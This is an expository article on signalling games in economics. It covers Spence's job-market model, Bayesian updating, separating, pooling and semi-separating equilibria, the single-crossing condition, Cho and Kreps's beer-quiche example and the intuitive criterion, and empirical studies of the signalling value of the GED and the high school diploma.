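# Signalling games and reputation: why signals must be costly to be believed, and how a reputation for toughness is built

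## What a signalling game is

A signalling game is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. One party knows something that matters to a second party, who can only infer it from what the first does. Economists built the model for markets in which buyers cannot see the quality of what they buy. Biologists have since used the same reasoning to explain deer antlers, and political scientists have used it to study threats between states.

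The standard example is hiring, where an employer cannot tell how productive an applicant will be. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer pays for a worker before he finds out what she is worth. Jobs take time to learn, training costs money, and a contract may bind him for a while. The applicant has a better idea of her own ability, but he cannot rely on what she tells him, because an applicant of low ability has every reason to claim high ability. He can, however, observe what she has done, above all her education.

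Suppose that half of all applicants are able and would produce 2 units of value for the employer, while the other half would produce 1. These output figures are from Spence's example. An employer who cannot tell the applicants apart expects 1.5 from anyone he hires, and competition from other employers pushes the wage to 1.5. Able applicants then earn less than they produce, and the rest earn more than they produce. All applicants would like the employer to believe they are able, whether or not they are.

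### The parts of the game

Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, set out the general form of the game, which has two players, a sender and a receiver. The sender has a type, which is whatever she privately knows about herself, in this case her ability. The receiver does not know the type but starts with a probability for each possible one, and both players know these probabilities. The sender chooses a signal, an action that the receiver can see. The receiver then chooses a response, and the game ends.

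Each player's payoff may depend on the type, the signal and the response. The applicant gets her wage minus the cost of her education in money, time and effort, which may differ between able and less able applicants. The employer gets what the applicant produces minus her wage. Kreps and Sobel's running example is the sale of a used car, and Wolitzky's *Lecture 3* (2024) adds cases from finance and monetary policy.

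| Situation | Sender's type | Signal | Receiver's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | The worker's ability | Education | The wage |
| Sale of a used car | Whether the car is sound | Length of the warranty | The price a buyer offers |
| First sale of a firm's shares | The value of the firm | The fraction the owner keeps | The price investors pay |
| Monetary policy | How much the central bank cares about inflation | Inflation in the first period | The inflation the market expects |

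By definition, the informed party moves first in a signalling game. If the employer instead posted a menu of contracts and the applicant picked one, the uninformed party would move first, which economists call screening.

Spence divided the attributes an employer can see in an applicant into signals, which she can alter, and indices, which she cannot. Education is a signal because she can spend time and money to get more of it. Race and sex are indices, and so is age, because she cannot control how it changes. The classification depends partly on what is at stake. Spence counted house ownership as an index in the market for loans because, although anyone can in principle buy a house to impress a lender, it costs so much more than the better loan is worth that nobody would buy one for that reason. Signalling does not require an intention to communicate, so a student who studies because graduates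 earn more is signalling whether or not she thinks of it that way.

Spence took the words "signal" and "index" from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who distinguished them slightly differently. In his 1970 book, *The Logic of Images in International Relations*, a signal was something a state could produce easily, whether true or false. An index was behaviour too costly to fake, or too much a part of what the state is. In *Robert Jervis*, a profile written in 2000, Snyder equates Jervis's signals with what scholars now call cheap talk, and his indices with costly signals. Spence calls a university degree a signal because the student chooses it, but the cost that makes it informative would put it closer to Jervis's indices. Game theorists have kept the broader sense, in which a signal is any observable action the sender chooses, whatever it costs.

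### How the receiver updates a belief

Suppose an evening course awards a certificate but teaches nothing of use on the job. Of 100 job applicants, 50 are able and 50 are less able. Sixty per cent of the able applicants take the course, as do 20 per cent of the less able, so 30 able applicants and 10 less able ones hold the certificate. An employer who meets a certificate holder should therefore put the chance that she is able at 30 in 40, or three in four.

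His belief before he saw the certificate, 0.5, is the prior. His belief afterwards, 0.75, is the posterior. The rule that leads from one to the other is Bayes' rule:

P(able, given a certificate) = (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

The numerator is the share of all applicants who are able and hold the certificate, and the denominator is the share who hold it. Of the 60 applicants without a certificate, 20 are able, so the employer's belief that such an applicant is able falls to one in three. If he pays each applicant what he expects her to produce, certificate holders earn 1.75 and the others about 1.33. Average pay across all 100 is still 1.5, because the course has made nobody more productive.

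Taking the course is informative only because of the difference between 60 and 20. If both groups had taken it at the same rate, the employer's belief would have stayed at 0.5, however hard the course was.

### Equilibrium, and the signal that nobody sends

The 60 and 20 percent have so far been assumed, but in a game they result from the applicants' choices, and applicants may want to choose differently. Suppose the effort of taking the course costs an able applicant 0.2 and a less able one 0.3, in the same units as wages. The certificate raises the wage by about 0.42, so everyone who skipped the course would have been better off taking it. Once applicants notice this, the percentages will change, and so will the employer's beliefs.

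In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best available, given the strategies of the others. A strategy here is a complete plan. The sender's plan lists what each type would do, and the receiver's lists a response to every possible signal, including signals that are never sent.

Those unsent signals allow Nash equilibria that rest on absurd threats. Kreps and Sobel give the extreme example of a receiver who threatens to blow up the world if he receives a certain signal. No sender will send it, so the receiver never has to carry out the threat. The threat therefore does him no harm and can form part of a Nash equilibrium, even though he would never carry it out if the signal arrived.

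Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules out such threats. In Wolitzky's definition, each type of sender must choose the signal that is best for her, given how the receiver will respond. After any signal that some type sends, the receiver must form his belief by Bayes' rule and respond optimally given that belief. After a signal that no type sends, his response must still be optimal under *some* belief about who sent it. No belief about an applicant makes it worthwhile to blow up the world, so that plan fails the last condition.

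Bayes' rule can't determine what the receiver should believe after a signal that nobody sends, because applying it would mean dividing zero by zero. The receiver's belief after such a signal is called an off-path belief, where "off-path" means outside what happens in equilibrium. The definition of equilibrium doesn't restrict this belief.

This freedom has large consequences even in the small example. Suppose every applicant takes the course. The certificate is then uninformative, everyone earns 1.5, and after the cost of the course an able applicant keeps 1.3 and a less able one 1.2. Whether anyone would do better by skipping it depends on what the employer would believe about an applicant without a certificate, whom he never meets. If he would be certain that she was less able, he would offer her 1. Skipping the course would save her 0.2 or 0.3 but lose her 0.5 in wages, so nobody skips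 it. Everyone taking the course remains an equilibrium as long as he would put her chance of being able at 0.2 or lower. If he would instead leave his estimate at 0.5, he would offer her 1.5, and everyone would drop the course.

There is also an equilibrium in which nobody takes the course, with the same abilities, costs and jobs as before. Everyone earns 1.5, and if the employer met a certificate holder, he would think her no more likely than anyone else to be able. The employer learns nothing in either equilibrium, but in the earlier one all the applicants pay for a useless course. They do so because the employer would think an applicant without a certificate less likely to be able, although no such applicant ever appears.

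Spence had already noticed that experience cannot correct such beliefs. He wrote that they are confirmed only in a "somewhat degenerate" sense, because there are no data that could contradict them. He concluded that a job requirement can persist even though it conveys no information and serves no purpose. He also concluded that if an employer's low opinion of some group leads its members to look for work elsewhere, the employer may never have the experience that would change his mind. Kreps and Sobel describe a receiver who assumes the worst about every unexpected signal as one who "threatens with beliefs". Game theorists have since proposed rules, called refinements, for deciding which off-path beliefs are reasonable.

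Equilibria are classified by how much the receiver learns. In a separating equilibrium, different types send different signals, so the signal reveals the type. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal, as in both versions of the evening course, and the receiver keeps his prior belief. In a semi-separating equilibrium, some type randomises, so the signal only partly reveals the type. For instance, all the able applicants take a course and so do some of the others. Sobel (2007) points out in *Signaling Games* that whether the receiver can draw an inference depends on the equilibrium. Whether a certificate is informative therefore depends on who takes the course and why.

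### Where the theory came from

The idea comes from the study of conflict as well as from economics. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked how a threat can be credible when carrying it out would hurt the person who made it. Part of his answer was that a party can gain by committing itself, that is, by visibly giving up its freedom to back down. Jervis's book combined Schelling's interest in bargaining with the sociologist Erving Goffman's account of how people manage the impressions they give, and applied both to states.

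Economists came to the problem through markets. George Akerlof's 1970 article on used cars showed what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Buyers will pay only for average quality, so owners of good cars refuse to sell, and the average keeps falling until, in the worst case, trade stops. Spence's job market has the same problem but also a possible solution, because the better sellers can do something to show their quality. In his article, which grew out of a Harvard dissertation, he thanked Schelling and Kenneth Arrow for directing him to new problems.

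Others reached similar ideas independently of Spence. Sobel credits the philosopher David Lewis with introducing signalling games in a 1969 study of convention. The biologist Amotz Zahavi published his account of wasteful animal displays in 1975, at almost the same time as Spence's work.

Early economic articles on signalling in similar markets reached conflicting conclusions, and a single article might contain many equilibria, among which its author chose by intuition. John Harsanyi had shown in the late 1960s how to analyse a game in which players lack information, by giving each player a type to which the other players assign probabilities. In the early 1980s game theorists added precise conditions on beliefs, including beliefs about moves that nobody makes, and applied these methods to signalling. According to Kreps and Sobel, the formal theory traced the early models' disagreements to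 unstated differences in the game each author had in mind, such as who moves first, but did not prove one model right and the others wrong.

### From one signal to a record

Spence notes at the start of his article that job applicants look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honesty or anything else. He later remarks that the cost of a signal takes the place of the reputation that more prominent players have to protect. A central bank, a large firm or a government can build a reputation, because it acts repeatedly before much the same audience.

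In this theory, a player's reputation is the probability that observers assign to its being a given type after seeing its past actions. They make the same inference as the employer, using the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. Suppose investors think there is a one in five chance that a central bank is the type that keeps inflation low every year, and that the other type does so in half of all years. After one year of low inflation, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the bank is the first type to one in three, after a second year to one in two, and after a third to two in three. One year of high inflation reduces it to zero, because the first type never allows it.

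Such a record is both a signal and an index. Spence classed criminal and service records as indices because nobody can alter them in retrospect, but the person chose the acts they record. The same is true of the bank's record. The "half of all years" was an assumption, like the 60 and 20 per cent, and an ordinary bank that knows how markets will read its record has a motive to hold inflation down in years when it would otherwise have let prices rise. In 1982 two pairs of economists, David Kreps with Robert Wilson and Paul Milgrom with John Roberts, worked out how strong that motive is for an established firm that faces one potential competitor after another.

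## How a signal separates one type from another

The evening course could not sort applicants because it was cheap enough for all of them to take. Spence worked out how much education an employer would have to require for only the able applicants to find it worth getting. As before, an able applicant produces 2 and a less able one produces 1. An amount of education y costs a less able applicant y and an able one y/2, in the same units as wages. Education does not make either type more productive.

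### The two constraints

Suppose the employer believes that applicants with at least a certain level of education, y*, are able and the rest are not. He therefore pays 2 to applicants who reach y* and 1 to everyone else. An applicant's wage doesn't rise if she stops short of y*, or rise further if she goes beyond it, so she chooses either no education or exactly y*.

A less able applicant keeps 1 if she gets no education and 2 − y* if she reaches the threshold. She stays out if

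1 > 2 − y*, which means y* > 1.

An able applicant keeps 2 − y*/2 if she reaches the threshold. She gets the education if

2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2.

Economists call these incentive constraints because each holds when one type prefers its own choice to the other type's. Any threshold between 1 and 2 satisfies both.

| Threshold y* | What a less able applicant keeps if she reaches it | What an able applicant keeps if she reaches it | Who reaches it, given that anyone can keep 1 without education |
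|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | Everyone |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | Only the able |
| 2.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | Nobody |

With a threshold of 0.8, the employer would discover that many of the people he pays 2 produce only 1, and he would have to change his beliefs. With a threshold of 1.5, every worker he hires produces what he expected, so he has no reason to change his beliefs, and the result is a separating equilibrium. Education has no effect on output, but an outsider might conclude that it doubles what workers produce.

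More than one threshold satisfies the constraints, and the choice among them affects how much able workers keep. Spence imagined men and women with the same mix of abilities and the same costs of education, and an employer who requires 1.1 units from men and 1.9 from women. Both thresholds lie between 1 and 2, so the employer's experience confirms his beliefs about each sex. After the cost of education, an able man keeps 1.45 and an equally able woman 1.05. This difference can last even if the employer is not prejudiced, because he pays both of them exactly what they produce.

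### Why expense is not enough

Now suppose education costs every applicant y, whatever her ability. The less able stay out only if the threshold y* is above 1, and the able take part only if it is below 1, so no threshold separates them. Making education more expensive does not help, because applicants who face the same cost and the same gain make the same choice. If reaching the threshold costs 0.9, everyone gets the education, and if it costs 5, nobody does.

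A signal can separate two types because it costs them different amounts. If a unit of education costs the less able a₁ and the able a₂, the education threshold that separates them has to lie between 1/a₁ and 1/a₂. This range narrows as the two costs get closer and disappears when they are equal.

The general form of this requirement is the single-crossing condition, under which more of the signal must always be relatively less costly, or more worthwhile, for the type that wants to be recognised. In Spence's example, a less able applicant needs a wage rise of 1 to make up for one more unit of education, while an able applicant needs only 0.5. Kreps and Sobel explain the name with a graph that has education on the horizontal axis and the wage on the vertical axis. Each line joins all the combinations that an applicant finds equally good. The lines for less able applicants are twice as steep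 as those for able ones, so a line for one type can cross a line for the other only once.

So whenever a less able applicant would accept more education for a higher wage, an able applicant would be strictly better off accepting it. Kreps and Sobel show that under this condition the abler type never gets less education than the less able type in any equilibrium. Both types may still get the same amount, so the condition makes separation possible but does not guarantee it. The condition also does not hold in every situation that economists treat as signalling. For example, Kreps and Sobel consider it unnatural in models of litigation, where a plaintiff signals a strong case by demanding a large settlement.

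Whether a signal meets the condition also depends on what the receiver wants to know. Spence points out that a signal's cost may fall with one kind of ability but not another. A hard mathematics course might separate good engineers from poor ones but reveal nothing about who can sell. The types need not differ in effort, either. Perri (2011), in *Spence Revisited*, notes that a graded course can distinguish students who all pay the same to attend, as long as the more able students are more likely to do well.

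Even the right difference in costs may fail to separate applicants if they cannot choose a suitable amount of education. Spence supposes that education comes only in amounts of one or three units. Three units cost an able applicant 1.5, which is more than the extra wage of 1. One unit costs a less able applicant exactly 1, so she loses nothing by getting it too, and one unit does not set the able apart. A course of 1.5 units would have worked if it were available.

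### Who pays for the information

If nobody signals and the two groups are equally large, every applicant earns 1.5. Under separation, the less able earn 1. The able earn 2 but pay y*/2 for their education, and since y* is above 1, they keep less than 1.5. Both groups are worse off than they would be without signalling. With a threshold of 1.5, for example, an able applicant keeps 1.25. She still does better to get the education, because without it the employer would take her for less able and pay her 1.

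Total output is the same in both cases. The difference is the money and effort that the able put into education, which in this example averages 0.375 per applicant across both groups. A higher threshold increases this amount without making the employer's judgement more accurate.

The able can gain from separation if there are few enough of them. Let q be the share of less able applicants, so that the wage without signalling is 2 − q. The able do better under separation if

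2 − y*/2 > 2 − q, which means y* < 2q.

Since y* must be above 1, this is possible only if q is greater than one half, so the able must be a minority. Suppose one applicant in five is able. Without signalling, everyone earns 1.2. With a threshold of 1.2, an able applicant keeps 1.4 and a less able one keeps 1. The average across all applicants is then 1.08, so the able gain less in total than the others lose. If the threshold were 1.9, the able would keep only 1.05 and would also be worse off than without signalling.

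In the example, the able can gain from separation only if they are a minority, because education costs them half as much as it costs the less able. More generally, Spence shows that the able can gain only if q, the less able's share of applicants, is greater than a₂/a₁, the ratio of the able's cost to that of the less able. If that ratio were one tenth, the able could gain while making up almost nine tenths of applicants.

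### The least-cost separating outcome

The lowest threshold that separates the groups wastes the least. Economists call the result the least-cost separating outcome, or the Riley outcome, after John Riley. In Perri's definition, the less able get no education and the able get the smallest amount that induces the types to separate. In Spence's example this amount is 1, which costs an able applicant 0.5 and leaves her with 1.5. A less able applicant is indifferent at exactly 1, and the definition assumes that she stays out. Spence required her to be strictly better off staying out, so one unit did not separate the groups in his example with lumps of one or three units. If the smaller lump were 0.9 units, separation would fail under either assumption.

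Competition might push the threshold down. Suppose all employers require 1.5 units of education, and then one offers a wage of 1.9 to anyone with 1.1 units. An able applicant would keep 1.35 instead of 1.25, so she accepts. A less able applicant would keep only 0.8, so she still prefers a wage of 1 without education. The employer profits because it pays 1.9 for workers who produce 2. According to Perri, Spence doubted that firms had much incentive to try this, while Riley argued in 1975 that such experiments would eliminate every threshold except the lowest, and perhaps that one too.

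The lowest threshold could fail too. If only one applicant in five is less able, the average applicant produces 1.8. An employer could then offer everyone 1.7, regardless of education, and still make a profit. The able would prefer that to the 1.5 they keep under the least-cost outcome. Game theorists later gave a different argument for the least-cost outcome, the intuitive criterion, which restricts what an employer may believe about an applicant with an unexpected amount of education.

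So far the information has been useless to society, because each worker produces the same amount in any job. Perri examines a version with two kinds of job, taken from an appendix to Spence's book. Suppose an able worker produces 2 in a skilled job and a less able worker produces 1 there, while both produce 1.5 in an unskilled job. Education again costs able workers half as much as less able ones. The least-cost threshold is now 0.5 units, and an able worker who reaches it keeps 1.75.

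If fewer than half of the workers are able, employers who can't tell them apart put everyone in unskilled jobs and pay 1.5. Signalling moves the able to skilled jobs and leaves the others with the same 1.5, so nobody loses. If more than half are able, employers without signals would put everyone in skilled jobs, and signalling helps by moving the less able to work they do better. This benefit exceeds the cost of the education until the able reach two thirds of the workforce. Between two thirds and three quarters, the able still gain by signalling, but their education costs more than the better placement is worth. Above three quarters, they would rather accept the common wage, and Perri assumes that they then stop signalling. Wasteful signalling therefore occurs only in a fairly narrow range, and he concludes that it is not the most likely outcome when placing people in the right jobs brings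 substantial gains.

### The evidence from diplomas

Spence's *Signaling, Screening, and Information* (1981) sets out three possible reasons why people with more education earn more. Education might only reveal ability, it might create skills, or employers might use it to ration a limited number of well-paid jobs. In all three cases, people who can get education more easily get more of it and end up with higher pay, so ordinary data on schooling and wages look much the same. To decide between the explanations, one would have to know what educated people would have produced without their education, and what others would have produced with it.

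Two groups of researchers avoided part of this problem by comparing people with nearly the same skills, only some of whom held a certificate. An employer who sees the certificate but not the exam score will treat someone who barely passed like any other holder. If people who barely passed earn more than people with the same skills who barely failed, the difference comes from the signal.

Tyler, Murnane and Willett (2000), in *Estimating the Labor Market Signaling Value of the GED*, studied the GED, an American certificate that people who left high school early can earn by passing five tests. Each state chose its own pass mark, subject to a national minimum. In 1990, someone who scored at least 40 on every test but averaged below 45 passed in Texas and failed in New York. The researchers looked up the 1995 earnings of people who had taken the tests in 1990 at ages 16 to 21.

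One comparison used candidates whose scores were good enough in many states but not in New York or Florida. Among white candidates, those with the certificate earned $9,628 a year and those without it $7,849, a gap of $1,779. Differences between the states' economies might explain part of that gap. Among higher-scoring candidates, who held the certificate in all these states, the gap between the two groups of states was only $305. Subtracting it leaves an effect of about $1,470. A comparison based on Texas and three other states with the lowest pass mark gave $1,531. Another gave $907, which Tyler and colleagues consider too low because some people in the group without a certificate had later retaken the tests and passed. Tyler and colleagues put the value of the signal at 10 to 19 per cent of earnings.

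These estimates are imprecise, with a margin of error of about $1,300 either way on the $1,470 and about $1,000 on the $1,531. The researchers also worried that in states with low pass marks, some capable candidates might have done just enough to pass, which would make the certificate look more valuable than it was. When they allowed for this, their estimates ranged from $612 to $1,715, and none was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The timing is also odd, because a signal in Spence's model matters most at hiring, but certificate holders in the New York and Florida comparison earned less than the others for the first two years and moved ahead only later. One possible explanation is that the certificate helped people get jobs that offered training.

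Tyler and colleagues found no significant effect for candidates from ethnic minorities. They suggest that employers may have read the same certificate differently for these candidates. An employer learns less from a certificate if people obtain it for reasons unrelated to their ability or drive. In Florida in 1995, about 17 per cent of the young minority men who earned the certificate did so in prison, compared with 4 per cent of the young white men. Many other candidates took the tests because a government training programme more or less required it. By a rough estimate, two such programmes accounted for 37 per cent of the certificates awarded to minority candidates in 1990 and 12 per cent of those awarded to white candidates. The researchers could not test this explanation directly, and the evidence they cite from other studies is mixed.

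Clark and Martorell (2014), in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, studied Texas and Florida, where pupils had to pass an exit exam to receive an ordinary diploma. They compared the later earnings of pupils who had barely passed with those of pupils who had barely failed. Yettick (2014), reporting on the study for *Education Week*, puts the sample at 89,197 pupils who had reached the end of their final year without passing and had one last chance to do so. The researchers followed them for up to 11 years. Those just above the pass mark earned virtually the same as those just below it. However, pupils who had failed badly earned significantly less than those who had barely failed, so the labour market rewarded something the exam measured.

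A study may find no effect because it was too small to detect one. In an earlier version under the same title, Martorell and Clark (2010) could rule out an effect of 8 per cent in each state, and of more than 5 or 6 per cent when they combined the two states. A diploma might still raise earnings by 3 or 4 per cent.

The two results are therefore closer than they look. At the bottom of their margins of error, the two larger estimates for the equivalency certificate are roughly 2 and 6 per cent of earnings, which overlaps with the range that the diploma study could not rule out. A later literature review, *The GED* (Heckman, Humphries and Mader, 2010), found that the equivalency certificate had minimal value in the labour market. Tyler and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that the benefit goes mainly to the least skilled holders and disappears in an average over all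 of them.

The credentials themselves may also differ. An employer has little else to go on when judging someone who dropped out of school, so a certificate might change his opinion. The pupils in the diploma study had all completed twelve years of school, whether or not they passed, and an employer could learn that from a job application. Yettick reports the researchers' suggestion that employers rely instead on references, work histories and interviews, in which case a diploma adds little to what they already know.

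Or perhaps employers never find out who has a diploma. Yettick writes that in the 1980s, 1,200 applicants to the insurer Nationwide gave it permission to request their school records, and it received 93 replies. If pupils who failed can claim a diploma without much risk, employers cannot pay them less for lacking one. But applicants could presumably lie about an equivalency certificate too, so this does not by itself explain why the results differ.

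Neither study tests Spence's model as a whole. Both compare people of the same ability, so they cannot show whether education costs abler people less, as separation requires. Both also isolate the effect of a certificate from that of the schooling behind it. The pupils' twelve years of school in Texas and Florida may also have been a signal, but comparing people who all completed those years cannot show its value. The results for weak pupils and early leavers also do not carry over to university degrees.

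It is also unknown whether a certificate benefits anyone but its holder. Tyler and colleagues point out that it might raise the pay of those who have it entirely at the expense of those who don't, in which case society loses whatever the candidates spent on it. If it helps employers put people in suitable jobs, the gain could outweigh that loss, but only if some candidates reach the pass mark and others don't.

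## When different types send the same signal

A threshold of 1.5 units of education separates able applicants from the rest only if the employer pays 1 to applicants without education. Suppose he treats them as average and pays them 1.5, while still offering 2 to anyone who reaches the threshold. An able applicant would then keep 1.25 if she got the education and 1.5 if she didn't, so she skips it, and so does everyone else. Only the employer's opinion of applicants without education has changed, and his experience confirms it, since the people he hires produce 1.5 on average.

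### Spence's two pools

Spence worked out when a pooling equilibrium of this kind is possible. Let q again be the share of less able applicants, so that an average applicant produces 2 − q. The able do without education if

2 − q > 2 − y*/2, which means y* > 2q.

In this equilibrium, the employer may think highly of educated applicants and would pay 2 to any he met, but education would cost an able applicant more than it added to her wage.

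In Spence's other pooling equilibrium, everybody gets the same useless amount of education. The employer is certain that anyone below y* is less able and pays her 1, and he treats anyone who reaches y* as average. A less able applicant gets the education if

2 − q − y* > 1, which means y* < 1 − q.

An able applicant also gets the required education, because it costs her half as much. If half of the applicants are less able and the employer requires 0.4 units of education, everyone earns 1.5. After paying for their education, the able keep 1.3 and the less able keep 1.1. Everyone would keep the full 1.5 if nobody had to study. Spence points out that this equilibrium exists under the same condition even when education costs both types the same and no requirement could separate them.

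Two groups with identical abilities and costs may also settle into different kinds of equilibrium. Suppose able men get 1.1 units of education, while other men and all women get none. Able men earn 2, which leaves 1.45 after the cost of their education, and other men earn 1. All women earn 1.5, so able women end up slightly better off than able men. Spence argues that the wage differences between the groups come from what employers believe about each one. An outsider who saw that women earn less than educated men would therefore be wrong to conclude that a lack of education keeps women's productivity down.

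### When only some of the less able imitate

With half of the applicants less able, a requirement of 0.75 units is too low to separate the types and too high for everyone to meet, but it can support a semi-separating equilibrium. Of 100 applicants, all 50 able ones and about 17 of the 50 less able ones get the education. The employer therefore believes an educated applicant has a three in four chance of being able, and pays her 1.75. A less able applicant keeps 1 with or without the education, so she has no reason to change her choice. An able applicant keeps 1.375 with the education.

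The share of imitators adjusts until this balance holds. If more of the less able applicants got the education, the employer would lower the wage for it and they would regret the expense. If fewer did, the wage would rise and more of them would get it. The employer's belief moves from 0.5 to 0.75, as it did with the evening course, but here the applicants' own choices determine the percentages.

### Beer and quiche

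The intuitive criterion is the best-known rule for discarding some of these equilibria. Cho and Kreps (1987) illustrated why it is needed in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, using a story about breakfast.

In a game that Cho and Kreps describe, a man has a 90 per cent chance of being surly and a 10 per cent chance of being a wimp. Surly men prefer beer for breakfast and wimps prefer quiche. A second man sees the breakfast and decides whether to challenge the first to a duel. He would like to fight a wimp but not a surly man, so he challenges only if he thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance of facing a wimp. The first man gets 1 point for having the breakfast he prefers and 2 points for avoiding the duel.

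| Type and breakfast | Points without a duel | Points with a duel |
|---|---|---|
| Surly, beer | 3 | 1 |
| Surly, quiche | 2 | 0 |
| Wimp, quiche | 3 | 1 |
| Wimp, beer | 2 | 0 |

The types can't separate. If only wimps ate quiche, each wimp would have to fight and would get 1 point, but a wimp who drank beer would get 2. In one pooling equilibrium, everybody drinks beer. The second man learns nothing from the breakfast and doesn't fight, because nine men in ten are surly. If a wimp switched to quiche, the second man would take him for a wimp and challenge him, so he sticks with beer.

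In another pooling equilibrium, everybody eats quiche. Again there is no duel, so wimps get 3 points and surly men get 2. A surly man would rather have beer, but he doesn't order it because the second man would take a beer drinker for a wimp and duel him. The definition of equilibrium allows this belief because nobody orders beer. The belief is still odd, since wimps dislike beer.

*The Cho-Kreps Intuitive Criterion* (2017), a teaching handout, splits the rule into two conditions. An equilibrium fails if both hold for some unexpected signal. The first is that some type would gain by sending the signal if the receiver recognised that type. The second is that no other type could gain by sending it, whatever the receiver believed.

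In the equilibrium where everybody eats quiche, a wimp gets 3 points. He could get at most 2 by ordering beer, whatever the second man concluded. A surly man gets 2 points with quiche and would get 3 with beer if the second man recognised him as surly. The second man should therefore infer that anyone who orders beer is surly and leave him alone. Surly men will then order beer, and the equilibrium breaks down.

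In the equilibrium where everybody drinks beer, a surly man gets 3 points and could get at most 2 by ordering quiche. A wimp gets 2 and could get 3 by ordering quiche if nobody challenged him. The second man should therefore infer that anyone who orders quiche is a wimp, and challenge him. That would leave the wimp with 1 point, so no wimp orders quiche. This equilibrium passes because the belief that sustains it is the one the criterion calls for.

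Cho and Kreps defended the rule informally by imagining that the man gives a short speech with his order, explaining that a wimp would have no reason to order beer. Wolitzky reports an objection, known as the Stiglitz critique, that if players can make such speeches, the game should include the speeches and the conclusions drawn from them.

A later argument, which Wolitzky attributes to Tommaso Denti, doesn't rely on speeches. It assumes that the second man must make a small effort to find out what the first one ate. If everyone ate quiche, he wouldn't bother to check for beer, so the threat to fight beer drinkers would disappear and surly men would drink beer. If every wimp drank beer too, the second man would stop checking, and wimps would go back to quiche. When checking takes little enough effort, the result is a semi-separating equilibrium in which a few wimps eat quiche, just enough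 to make checking worthwhile. As the effort required approaches zero, so does the share of wimps who eat quiche.

### The same test in the job market

Suppose half of the applicants are less able, nobody gets any education and everyone earns 1.5. One applicant then gets 0.75 units of education. The employer could pay her at most 2, so after the cost of the education a less able applicant would keep at most 1.25, less than the 1.5 she already earns. An able applicant would keep 1.625 if the employer recognised her ability. By the intuitive criterion, he should conclude that the applicant is able and pay her 2. Able applicants therefore start getting the education, and the two types no longer send the same signal.

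Any amount between 0.5 and 1 would have the same effect. The argument also rules out every other pool in Spence's example, because a rise in the wage to 2 is worth the same to both types. Extra education that would cost a less able applicant the whole rise would cost an able applicant only half of it, so slightly more education would benefit only the able. The same reasoning rules out the semi-separating equilibrium, in which the able keep 1.375. An applicant with 1.05 units of education would keep 1.475 if she was able and at most 0.95 if she was not.

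Wasteful separating equilibria also fail the test. If the able get 1.5 units, one of them could get 1.1 instead, and the employer should still recognise her, because a less able applicant who did the same would keep at most 0.9, less than she would keep by getting none. With two types, the only outcome that passes is the least-cost separating one, where the able get 1 unit.

Kreps and Sobel mention a deeper justification for the criterion. In games with finitely many types, signals and responses, an equilibrium that fails it also fails the more demanding test of strategic stability, except when payoffs coincide in special ways. Roughly, strategic stability requires an outcome to survive any small mistakes the players might make. Spence's applicants can choose any amount of education, so the result applies to them only by analogy.

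### When nearly everyone is able

The criterion is harder to accept when few applicants are less able. If one in ten is, everyone earns 1.9 without education. An able applicant who got 0.15 units of education would keep 1.925 if the employer recognised her as able, while a less able one would keep at most 1.85, so the criterion eliminates this pool as well. That leaves the least-cost separating outcome, in which the able keep 1.5 and the less able keep 1. Both types are worse off than in the pool, even though it was eliminated because able applicants could gain by standing out.

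Even if 99 used cars in 100 are sound, the owners of sound cars must offer warranties long enough that the owner of a bad car wouldn't match them. The required length doesn't depend on how many bad cars there are, but if there are none, no warranty is needed. Kreps and Sobel suggest that this may be the least appealing feature of the theory. In Spence's example, able applicants keep 1.5 after the cost of education, even if only one applicant in 100 is less able. They would get 1.99 if employers paid every applicant the same wage, based on average productivity.

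The argument against the pool also has a gap. It assumes that a less able applicant can always earn 1.9 without education. But if all the able applicants get 0.15 units, an applicant without education must be less able, and the employer should pay her 1. She would then do better to get the 0.15 units too. That would leave her with 1.75 if the employer still paid 1.9 to applicants he couldn't tell apart, or 1.85 if he paid 2. Once less able applicants get the 0.15 units, having them no longer shows that an applicant is able.

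Kreps and Sobel report the general criticism that if an equilibrium is suspect, its payoffs can't be a fixed standard for judging who would gain by leaving it. A defender could reply that one applicant with 0.15 units doesn't change what the employer pays everyone else, so the first to try it would gain. That shows how the pool might be disturbed, but not that the market would then settle at 1 unit.

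In 1993 George Mailath and two colleagues proposed an alternative called undefeated equilibrium. As Kreps and Sobel describe it, the receiver should interpret an unexpected signal, where possible, as an attempt by some types to move to another equilibrium that they prefer. If one applicant in ten is less able, 1 unit of education can't be such an attempt, because able applicants already get 1.9 in the pool and would keep only 1.5 in the separating equilibrium. If eight in ten are less able, the wage in the pool is only 1.2, so the employer should take an applicant with 1 unit to be able, and the pool breaks down.

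| Less able applicants | What everyone keeps if nobody gets education | What the able keep under least-cost separation | Outcome under the intuitive criterion | Outcome under undefeated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.9 | 1.5 | Separation | Nobody gets education |
| 4 in 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 | Separation | Nobody gets education |
| 6 in 10 | 1.4 | 1.5 | Separation | Separation |
| 8 in 10 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Separation | Separation |

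Perri uses this rule to work out when able workers stop signalling in his model with two kinds of job. They stop when the share of workers who are able exceeds a threshold, which depends on what each type produces in each job and on the costs of education. With the outputs and costs in the earlier example, the threshold is three quarters.

### More than two types

The intuitive criterion also loses much of its force when there are more than two types. Suppose equal numbers of workers produce 1, 2 and 3, and a unit of education costs them 1, 1/2 and 1/3 respectively. The best workers get 3 units and earn 3, while the other two types get none and earn 1.5. To distinguish herself from the weakest workers, a middling worker needs more than 1.5 units, because the weakest would be willing to get up to that much if it might let them pass for the best and earn 3. But the middling worker can count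 on a wage of only 2, and more than 1 unit isn't worth it at that wage. The partial pool therefore passes the intuitive criterion.

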